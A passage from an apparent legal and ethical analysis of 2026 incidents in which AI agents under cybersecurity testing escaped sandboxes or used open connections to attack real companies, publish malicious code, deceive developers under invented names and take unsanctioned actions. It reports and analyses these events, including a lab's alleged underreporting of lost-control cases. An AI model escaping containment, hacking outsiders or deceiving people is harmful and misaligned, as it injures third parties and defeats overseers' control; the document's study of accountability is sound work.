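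The company with the shared name would have good evidence of carelessness. Anthropic and Irregular gave a hacking agent an open connection that neither had checked, set no clear scope, and didn't watch the runs live. In 2008, NIST had warned penetration testers about hitting strangers' systems by mistake, so a court could find that this risk was foreseeable long before anyone tested AI agents.

Anthropic might reply that nobody could have foreseen that a model would look for a real company after being told it was offline. That argument is weaker for tests run since July. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to claim ignorance, given the attention the Hugging Face attack received.

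California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, also prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force during all the known incidents of that year. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

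AB 316 would stop Anthropic from arguing that it owes nothing because Claude acted on its own. The law is narrow because the victim still has to prove everything else, and defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. Anthropic could argue that Irregular had caused the problem by leaving the machines connected. It could also blame the victim for poor security, if that had helped Claude get in. If a jury put 20% of the fault on the victim, it would reduce a $10,000 award to $8,000.

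AB 316 also doesn't relieve a plaintiff suing under the CDAFA of having to prove that the defendant acted knowingly. A company that says it didn't know about an attack is denying part of the plaintiff's case, not offering the AI's autonomy as an excuse. A judge might see the two arguments as the same, but AB 316 has no provision that treats a developer as knowing whatever its AI does.

A negligence claim faces another obstacle in California, where courts generally don't award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant also injured someone or damaged property. The deleted records might count as damaged property, though courts could disagree. If Claude had only copied data, the company would find it harder to recover the cost of investigating.

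### Terms of service and personal data

Websites usually make people accept terms of service before opening an account. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, which a platform can prove without showing what anyone intended. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks this may be the most immediate legal claim in AISI's case, since GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms. At least under California law, which follows a uniform act adopted by most US states, software can form a contract for its user even if nobody read the terms, so AISI may not be able to defend itself by saying that none of its staff agreed to them.

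But the contract would be with GitHub. Sinan Can Demir, the student who exposed the malicious code, and the maintainer of myNetwork were not parties to it, so they probably couldn't sue AISI for breaking it. The company with the shared name might have terms on its own website, but it would need to show that Claude or the testers had accepted them.

Demir and the maintainer might instead consider a claim for deceit, because the agent sent them false statements under invented names. Lowenstein Sandler lists misrepresentation among the legal issues in the case. A claimant in deceit normally has to show that they relied on a false statement and suffered a loss as a result. The maintainer refused the code and Demir stood by his warning, so reliance would be hard to prove. A claimant would also have to identify someone at AISI who knew that the statements were false.

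Data protection law may give the people affected a better claim. AISI's agent researched two developers and worked out when one was likely to be online. Under UK law, people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss if an organisation breaks the rules on handling personal data. An organisation based in Britain must follow those rules even when the person lives abroad. AISI could answer that it never decided to collect the information. That answer would be less convincing for the transcripts, because AISI chose to keep and share them for its investigation, although it had good reasons and limited who could read them.

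The users of the company with the shared name may also have claims, though not necessarily against the tester. California's consumer privacy law lets people sue a business over certain data breaches if it failed to take reasonable security measures, so the defendant would be the company that Claude broke into. When the law was passed, it set damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, without requiring proof of financial loss. Small businesses may fall outside the law, but a larger one with weak passwords could have to pay its users for an attack that began in someone else's test.

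### When little was lost

If the company with the shared name spent $4,500 investigating the attack and restoring its records, and lost no customers, it couldn't sue under the CFAA on that basis because its loss would be below the $5,000 threshold. Even if its loss were higher, the statute usually limits damages in such cases to economic ones, so they wouldn't cover the stress on its staff.

The CDAFA has no $5,000 minimum. A computer's owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything, and a court can order the defendant to pay the owner's legal fees. That would make a small case affordable, but the company would first have to prove that Anthropic or Irregular acted knowingly. If it sued for negligence, it wouldn't need to prove knowledge, but it would normally have to pay its own legal fees, which could easily exceed $4,500.

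WSGR Data Advisor mentions trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's belongings, as another option the Ninth Circuit left open. California's Supreme Court has held that unauthorised use of a computer system supports this claim only if it harms the system or interferes with the owner's use of it. Deleting the records might meet that test. The claim also normally requires an intentional act, so the testers' intent is again a problem.

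A platform that proves a breach of contract can win a token sum even if it lost nothing. In a British data protection claim, Demir would have to prove that he was distressed, and awards for mild distress tend to be small.

Testers therefore face little legal risk from victims of minor attacks, who are more likely to settle quietly than to sue. A regulator or attorney general has more reason to sue, because public authorities can seek penalties and changes in a company's conduct without proving that any one victim lost a great deal.

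### Lawsuits and investigations by December 2026

State officials reacted within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI in early August to demand that it keep all records of the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over its oversight and safeguards.

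The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) then sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its complaint, dated 29 September, alleges that OpenAI broke the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing its agents to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST cites AB 316 to pre-empt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. The case could show whether AB 316 helps a plaintiff prove knowledge. LASST may first have to show that it has the right to sue over an attack on another organisation's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

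In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, and the agency also planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

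The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has used this power against firms that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. It wouldn't need to prove that anyone intended to hack. It could, for example, compare what a company told the public about its testing with what the company did. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. That was his opinion about what the law should do. The subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law.

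California brought the largest case so far on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state's two claims avoid most of the difficulty over intent. They are a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim of public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

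In the first claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. In the second, for nuisance, it argues that the risk unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs the tests' value to society. The nuisance claim may be harder to win, because the agents attacked a limited number of organisations and the state relies partly on what could happen in future.

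Some of the complaint's facts match what OpenAI has published, including the main events of the July attack, but others are so far only the state's account. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours.

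Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. The number comes from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. An agent that reached the internet without permission could be counted even if it attacked nobody, so the figure doesn't mean OpenAI's models carried out 80 successful hacks.

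The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's published account on one point. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has said that its own alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then contacted Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, and internal records should show which account is correct.

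The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson countered that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found.

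The state may also quote OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". OpenAI wrote this after the attack, so it is better evidence of what the company learned than of what it should have foreseen. The alerts of May, June and early July are more useful to the state.

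California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person who received one. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover what the attack cost it. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

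## Who is accountable when a contractor or a state body runs the test

How a test is organized affects whom a victim can sue and who has to explain what happened. So far, this report has described legal claims as if the tester were a single party. Irregular's tests involved an AI company and a contractor, and each controlled things that the other relied on. AISI ran its July test on its own systems, but it is part of the British government, and claims against governments follow special rules.

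### Who controlled what in Irregular's tests

Anthropic and Irregular have between them described how they divided the work in Anthropic's cases:

| Part of the test | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| The model, with its classifiers off | Anthropic |
| The statement that Claude had no internet access | Anthropic |
| The fictional company, its name and its network | Irregular |
| The machines' internet connection | Irregular |
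| Records of the runs | Anthropic had transcripts, Irregular had logs |
| Power to stop the test | Both |
| Telling the victims of the first three cases | Anthropic |

Responsibility for the prompt is hard to assign. Irregular writes that the model's instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it, details that presumably came from Irregular. The firm stresses that nobody told the models to attack the real company, but the prompts set no scope that ruled it out, and either company could have noticed this.

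The AI Incident Database's *Irregular* page lists the firm as the "deployer" in the attack on the company with the shared name. Irregular built the environment and left it connected, but Anthropic decided to run the model without its classifiers and could have checked the connection first.

Both companies also had records that would have revealed the attacks. Irregular argues that monitoring these records is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, and existing tools flag the legitimate attacks too. This is a fair point about judging what an agent is doing, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked where the traffic was going. If a test is supposed to be offline, any connection to a public address other than the link to the model is a sign of a fault.

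The victims couldn't see either set of records. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence, so a victim that hasn't noticed an attack depends on the tester to report it. Irregular writes that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", and OpenAI reports that the victims in its case know they were attacked, but neither says who told them.

### One scenario or several

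In an account published in August, Irregular wrote that the problem came from a single scenario and that its customers' later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" from the one Anthropic had announced on 30 July. It said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

Anthropic had already written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular's description fits the attacks on the company with the shared name, but not the malicious PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. All of them shared one cause, an internet connection that should have been closed. Irregular seems to have counted that fault once, while Anthropic counted the attacks it led to.

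Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said a shared cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". Counting causes helps engineers work out how many faults to fix, but the number of organisations attacked matters more to the public and the people affected, and Irregular didn't give it.

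Irregular had earlier declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson said the investigation was still going on and the company could not "go into further details". That was reasonable in the first days, when a total might have changed, but Irregular could have published a provisional count and corrected it later, as Anthropic did.

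Irregular also wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", which implied that every affected customer had come forward. But Google, which already knew about its own case, said nothing publicly until September. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular more accurately refers to only "some of the relevant parties" completing their disclosures.

Woodward also found three different explanations of the shared name in Irregular's post. Irregular blames human oversight, but adds that the real domain was not widely known, and later warns that new domains can appear after a scenario is written. Only the last explanation would make the collision hard to prevent with a single check, and the post doesn't give the date the real domain was registered. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run is sensible whichever explanation is right, though the recheck could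 still miss obscure domains.

A low incident rate per simulation can still leave a substantial risk per job, because a typical job involves thousands of simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a job with 5,000 independent runs would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident. Irregular's rate was below 1 in 10,000, but the company hasn't said how far below or how many simulations it counted. Anthropic's July figure of 6 runs in 141,006 is consistent with a rate below 1 in 10,000.

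### What a contract can settle

A contract between an AI company and an evaluator can specify who checks the network, watches the runs and reports accidents. It can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other, often up to a limit. Robinson (2026) notes that the contract terms in the Irregular cases aren't public. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Irregular promised to keep the machines offline, or which company would ultimately pay if a victim won a lawsuit.

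Suppose the company with the shared name spends $30,000 on its response and wins that amount from Anthropic in a negligence case. If Irregular had promised to cover losses from its own configuration mistakes up to $10,000, Anthropic could recover $10,000 from Irregular and would pay the other $20,000. The victim would still get $30,000, because it never signed the contract and the limit doesn't apply to its claim.

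The victim could also sue Irregular, or both companies. In California, two parties that negligently cause the same financial loss can each be liable for all of it, which protects a victim if one of them can't pay. The contract then affects how the two companies divide the cost.

Anthropic might object that Irregular was an independent contractor, since courts generally don't hold a client liable for a contractor's carelessness as they would for an employee's. Anthropic's standard agreement for contractors describes them as independent and gives neither side power over the other's day-to-day activities, although nothing suggests that it governed Irregular's work. Such wording wouldn't settle the question anyway, because courts also look at who actually had control. Even if Irregular was independent, Anthropic could be liable for its own carelessness or, in some circumstances, for hiring someone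 to do especially dangerous work without proper precautions.

Contracts rarely give rights to people who didn't sign them. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start at a vendor and affect them. Such a requirement would help a company that already does business with Anthropic or Irregular. The company with the shared name had no reason to sign an agreement with either, and the volunteers who run a public code library can't negotiate with every firm that tests AI.

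The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that there is an accountability gap because a private contractor doesn't have to tell the people it harmed. The article wrongly links Irregular to the attack on Hugging Face, but its point about disclosure is largely right. Data breach laws usually require a business to warn people whose personal data it holds, but they don't clearly require a tester to warn a business that the tester's agent has broken into. A court might find such a duty in negligence law, but only if the victim learns of the attack and sues.

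Anthropic wrote in July that it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to the blameless postmortem, an engineering custom of investigating a failure without looking for someone to punish. Anthropic was committing to make repairs, which avoided the delay of two companies each waiting for the other to act. It was not offering to compensate anyone or admitting legal fault.

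A month later, Anthropic was more specific about its own part, acknowledging that its spring effort to improve security had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since set conditions for outside testers. It has also warned investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though companies going public routinely list such risks.

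### Suing the British government

AISI can't share the blame with a contractor in the same way, because it chose the prompt, the network and the monitoring for its July test. A person seeking compensation would sue AISI's parent department. Until 1947, British law generally prevented people from suing the Crown (the central government) for a civil wrong. The *Crown Proceedings Act* (1947) made the Crown liable in most cases as if it were a private adult, including for wrongs by its "servants or agents".

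An "agent" in this sense is a person or firm that acts for the Crown, not an AI agent. The act also makes the Crown liable for what an employee does only if the claimant could have sued that employee, a condition that fits software accidents poorly. Sinan Can Demir, the student who exposed the malicious code, would have to show not only that he had received false statements from the government's software but that someone at AISI had committed a wrong against him, for example by carelessly leaving the agents free to post on GitHub.

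Demir's negligence claim wouldn't fail just because the defendant is a state body. English courts apply much the same negligence rules to public bodies as to private ones when the body caused the harm. But those rules rarely compensate purely financial loss, and they don't cover annoyance or lost time. Demir would probably still do better with a data protection claim, because the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly binds the Crown.

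He lives in Texas and might prefer to sue there, but American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits. An exception covers some injuries and property damage inside the United States, but not claims for deceit. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court in Washington threw out the case because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. A court in Texas wouldn't have to follow that decision, but AISI would make the same argument because its staff ran the test from Britain.

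### Whether British hacking law binds the state

Britain's Computer Misuse Act doesn't mention the Crown, which matters because of a rule of interpretation that the UK Supreme Court considered in a case about smoking in prison. Paul Black, a prisoner with heart disease, complained that staff and other prisoners smoked where the law prohibited it. He wanted a confidential way to report them to the local authority, and the government replied that the smoking ban didn't apply to state prisons.

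In *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice*, Lady Hale (2017) restated the traditional rule that an act binds the Crown only through express words or "necessary implication". A court can find that implication if exempting the Crown would wholly defeat the act's purpose, but not merely because the act would work better if it covered the state. The judges declined to abolish the rule and Black lost, a result they reached "not without considerable reluctance", according to 1 Crown Office Row's *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017).

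Under this test, the Computer Misuse Act probably doesn't bind the Crown itself. Exempting the government wouldn't wholly defeat the act's purpose, because private hackers could still be punished. The best argument that the act does bind the Crown is that Parliament has often behaved as though it applied to officials. The act preserves certain law enforcement powers, and a 2016 law requires the intelligence agencies to get a warrant for many operations that would otherwise be hacking offences. Neither provision would seem necessary if officials were free to hack anyway. But an older case that Hale discusses gives reason to be wary of this kind of inference, because Parliament may include such provisions only as a precaution.

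An exemption for the Crown wouldn't necessarily protect every person who works for it. The barristers' chambers 6KBW distinguishes between what officials do as part of their job and what they do on their own account. The distinction comes from a 1904 case about a War Department driver whose steam engine broke a speed limit of two miles an hour. The limit didn't apply to him on Crown business, but one of the judges thought that a driver might be liable if the speeding was "his own personal act". An AISI employee who used a test agent to read a neighbour's email would clearly be acting personally, while one who ran an approved range would have a much better claim to the exemption. 6KBW adds that English law has no general defence of following orders, so a manager's instruction wouldn't excuse an employee if the offence applied.

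Nobody has tested these arguments on an AI evaluation, and AISI may not need them for the July attack, given the act's knowledge requirement. They would matter more if a government deliberately tested agents on strangers.

### Suing the American government

CAISI, the American institute, hasn't disclosed a similar incident. If one of its AI agents broke into a bakery's server in Ohio, the bakery would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for an employee's negligence if a private person would be liable under the relevant state's law. The bakery would first have to file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and give it six months to respond. It generally couldn't sue the employee personally for negligence at work.

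The act has exceptions, and the most important here protects "discretionary" functions. Since *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine that the government had licensed, courts have asked two questions:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a federal rule prescribed exactly what to do and the employee disobeyed it, the exception doesn't apply.
2. Was it the kind of choice that can involve public policy, such as weighing safety against cost?

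The government keeps its immunity if the answer to both is yes, even if the employee chose badly.

If NIST had a binding rule that hacking tests must run offline, and a CAISI employee connected one anyway, the bakery could sue. Without such a rule, a decision to open the connection for realism would probably be immune, because it involves weighing better results against a risk to outsiders. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court gave careless driving on government business as an example of conduct that isn't immune, because the driver's constant choices have nothing to do with policy. If an employee opened the connection by mistyping a router setting, the bakery could argue that the mistake was like careless driving, although lower courts don't all treat such mistakes alike.

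The exception can therefore protect an agency better when it takes a risk deliberately than when it makes a mistake. CAISI would be safer from a lawsuit if it had opened the connection on purpose, as AISI did, than if it had left it open by mistake, as Irregular did. This makes some sense because it keeps courts from second-guessing government policy, but it is hard on the bakery, which suffers the same loss either way.

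The act also excludes claims for misrepresentation and deceit, so a developer tricked by a CAISI agent would face a serious obstacle. It excludes claims for injuries suffered in foreign countries too, even if the careless decision was made in Washington. A programmer in Germany harmed by an American test would probably have no claim under the act.

The CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. CAISI is neither kind of agency. It is part of NIST, a standards and research body in the Department of Commerce, so the plain words of the exemption don't cover a test that CAISI runs alone.

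CAISI's staff might have a better claim to the exemption if they were helping an intelligence agency with its own operation. The activity would still have to be lawfully authorised, and approval to attack a simulated network does not cover entering a bakery's server. As with a private company, lack of intent to access that server would be a stronger defence to a criminal charge than the exemption.

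### Contractors that work for a government

Irregular's customers in the known incidents were private companies, and no published source shows the firm acting for a government in any of them. It therefore can't claim the protection that government contractors sometimes get. That protection could apply in another test, because governments also use outside firms. For example, SpecterOps helped AISI build its Zero Energy range.

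The American rule on the liability of government contractors dates from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government, and the altered current washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work. Contractors lose this protection if they go beyond their instructions or if the government had no power to give them.

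The Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016) that a contractor doesn't share the government's immunity if it breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The US Navy had hired a marketing agency to recruit sailors by text message, but had agreed to messages only for people who had opted in. A subcontractor sent them to more than 100,000 people, including José Gomez, who said he had never consented and sued under a federal law against unwanted calls and texts.

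If CAISI hired a firm to run a sealed test and the firm left it open to the internet, the firm would be in much the same position as the marketing agency. If CAISI had ordered the open connection and the firm had followed its instructions carefully, *Yearsley* might protect the firm. A court would still have to decide what the order covered. Permission to let an agent use the internet doesn't obviously include permission to attack the people on it, and CAISI can't authorize access to computers it doesn't own.

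A contractor to a foreign government has even less protection in American courts. In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the Pegasus spyware to governments, over attacks on about 1,400 users' devices. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign states and should share their immunity. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2021 because the law on foreign immunity covers states and their own agencies, not private companies that work for them.

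In December 2024, a judge found NSO liable under the CFAA and California's hacking law, and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. NSO had built a tool to break into phones, so its intent was much easier to prove than intent would be in an AI accident. But the ruling on immunity doesn't depend on intent, so a private firm that ran a test for AISI and harmed someone in California couldn't rely on the British government's immunity there.

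Under British law, the Crown is no more responsible for an independent contractor's mistakes than a private client would be. A victim could sue the contractor, or sue the government for its own failings, such as poor supervision.

### The arrests in Iowa

Public bodies within a state can also disagree about who may authorise a test. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to find weaknesses in its computer systems and buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two of the firm's testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got through a locked door of the Dallas County courthouse in Adel. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

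The two testers showed the deputies a letter of authorisation with the names of state officials to call. The deputies checked it and seemed satisfied, but the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had both men arrested. He argued that the courthouse belonged to the county and that state officials had no right to let anyone break into it. The testers faced charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, and spent most of a day in jail before their release on bail of $50,000 each.

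The court administration didn't fully support the testers at first. It acknowledged ordering the test but said it hadn't expected anyone to force their way into a building. The paperwork allowed the testers to pick locks but was inconsistent about what hours they could work. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020, more than four months after the arrests.

After seeing the letter, the first officers on the scene believed that the men weren't burglars. But Coalfire's client didn't own the courthouse it used. In their NIST guide, Scarfone and colleagues had told testers to get written consent from the owner of a network that hosts a client's systems. If Coalfire had followed similar advice for the building, it would have called the county. A government institute that tests AI agents on another public body's network would also need to check who has the authority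 to consent, because one department can't necessarily sign for another, and a national government may not be able to sign for a city.

DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff in 2021 for wrongful arrest and defamation, among other claims. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, the county agreed to pay them $600,000, so no jury decided whether the state's permission had been good enough.

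## Whether testing can justify risks to people who did not agree

A tester may have wronged a stranger even if a court finds that the tester owes that person nothing. The moral argument over the 2026 incidents depends largely on what the testers could have expected and whether they could have learned the same things without putting strangers at risk.

### Attacks, exposure and accidents

Attacking people on purpose without their consent is generally worse than exposing them to a risk of attack. The Minnesota researchers deceived Linux maintainers on purpose, because the deception was the experiment. A tester who connects a hacking agent to the internet may not want it to harm strangers but still have good reason to expect that it might. Other harm comes from accidents that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented, such as a hidden fault in equipment that the tester properly checked.

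Philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect distinguish in a similar way between harm people intend and harm they only foresee. Under the doctrine, people who foresee harm without intending it still need a good enough reason to go ahead, and in many versions they must also do what they can to reduce the harm.

No published evidence shows that anyone at the AI companies, Irregular or AISI wanted a model to attack a stranger. Some people still call the attacks deliberate. A reader commenting on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about AISI's test, argued that the testers knew how models behave without safeguards and ran them anyway. A tester who knew the risk did not necessarily want an attack, but would still bear some blame for one.

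The risk to outsiders was most clearly foreseeable in AISI's test, because its staff opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI says it didn't anticipate that agents would use the internet to act against real people, but Willison found the attacks unsurprising. By 5 August he had seen so many cases that he created a tag on his blog for accidental cyberattacks.

Schneier, a security researcher, concluded from the prompt AISI published that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. Another of his readers quoted a line from the prompt: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". A tester who gives an agent that instruction but no rules for using the internet has more reason to expect it to go too far.

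Irregular's tests are harder to judge, because the companies believed that the connection was closed. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But checking the connection would have revealed the mistake, so reasonable care would have prevented the incidents. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular's trouble with monitoring seemed like something to solve "before offering your testing services". The companies exposed strangers to risk through carelessness, which is less blameworthy than doing so knowingly.

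OpenAI's July test comes closest to a blameless accident in one respect, because nobody at the company knew about the software flaw its models used to escape. But after the warnings in May and early July, staff could have expected another escape, even if they couldn't have predicted the route.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe a case in which it would be unfair to blame the builder of a hacking agent. The builder uses the best safeguards available, but a user later replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. Blaming the builder would mean judging earlier precautions by what was only learned later. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, but its position differs from the builder's because it chose the newer models itself and,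 apart from their safety training, had put very little between them and the people on the internet.

### Putting a number on the risk

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21%. If each new run had the same chance, the probability of at least one unsanctioned action would be about 51% in three runs and 90% in ten. Anyone who repeated the test unchanged would almost certainly affect outsiders again and couldn't call the result an accident.

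AISI learned that figure only afterwards. Beforehand, it had its own research, in which the models tried to cheat in roughly 8% to 14% of runs, mostly in ways that had nothing to do with outsiders. Suppose a cautious tester had assumed that agents would cheat in 10% of runs, and that one attempt in a hundred would affect a stranger. Each run would then have a 0.1% chance of affecting someone, and the chance of this happening at least once in 122 runs would be about 11% (1 − 0.999¹²²). The one-in-a-hundred figure is hypothetical, but a tester could have calculated a worrying risk this way without predicting that an agent would invent a German engineer.

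Anthropic's first count was much lower, at 6 runs in 141,006. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 runs has about a 35% chance of including at least one such run, because the chance of none is (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 65%.

This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they were not. Four of the six attacked the same company in repeats of one scenario. If bad runs always came in groups of four, a batch of 10,000 would still contain 0.43 of them on average, but the chance of having any would fall to about 10%, and a batch that had any would have at least four.

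The 35% average also doesn't show how much the risk depends on whether the connection is open, which is what testers can most easily change. A batch should be much safer than the average if someone has confirmed that its connection is closed, and may be much more dangerous if it is open. Testers can check this before they start, and because the check takes so little effort, even a small risk to strangers is hard to justify without it.

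Anthropic also had some warning, because it had previously reported milder recklessness by its models, including a case in which Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

### The case for accepting some risk

Releasing an untested model could harm far more people than a test does. Anthropic argues that safety testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do, and that the results help it design safeguards. If a company released a model without knowing that it could plan a supply-chain attack, criminals might discover that ability before the company did.

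AISI's test revealed something important, which the institute called "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Schneier defended AISI in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) as "a good group" trying to think the problems through, and he thought it had drawn good lessons from the incident.

Supporters of testing can add that people accept many risks without being asked, such as the risk that drivers pose to pedestrians. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians benefit from roads, and open-source developers may benefit from better knowledge of AI. Happe and colleagues cite figures from Mozilla, which had been using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Mozilla made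 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

These are good reasons to test models, but they don't show that a test needs to involve strangers. AISI should compare a test on the open internet with the best closed test it could run, rather than with no test. AISI's simulated exercises after the incident revealed much the same fault in Mythos 5 without putting anyone at risk.

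A defender of open testing could answer, with some justification, that AISI knew what to simulate only because of the real attack. Anthropic acknowledges that, before its incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Closed tests reveal only the problems their designers allow for. But testers can ask outsiders to suggest scenarios and can vary them widely, and they should try this before relying on the public to discover what they missed.

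The comparison with driving also favours more restraint. Drivers need licences and insurance, must keep to speed limits, and have to pay for the damage they cause. The hacking tests had no comparable system to protect strangers. Mozilla's fixes don't support the argument either, because Mozilla was searching its own code and didn't need to attack anyone else's.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, also have less time to spare than the argument assumes. Happe and colleagues report that after people began sending AI-written security reports to cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025. Its maintainers then had to read about 20 reports to find a real problem, up from about seven. In early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. The reports have since improved, but good ones also take hours to check.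 A hostile patch takes up overworked maintainers' time even if it fails.

### Replicas, volunteers and consenting networks

Realism is a weak reason to permit acts that a task doesn't need. OpenAI says AISI classed GPT-5.6 Sol's two acts as unsanctioned partly because the task didn't require them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats the test environment as "part of the threat model", meaning that testers should plan for the possibility that the environment itself puts people at risk. Testers have several safer ways to make an environment realistic, though each has a drawback.

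Researchers can build copies of the services an agent might abuse. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) ran its attacks in isolated workspaces and used addresses ending in ".invalid", which the internet's naming system reserves so that they never lead to a real site. A copy of GitHub could let an agent register accounts and submit malicious code. It would be less useful for learning how GitHub's staff and defences respond, and an agent may behave differently if it notices that the site is fake. A simulated maintainer also can't show whether a real one would believe the agent.

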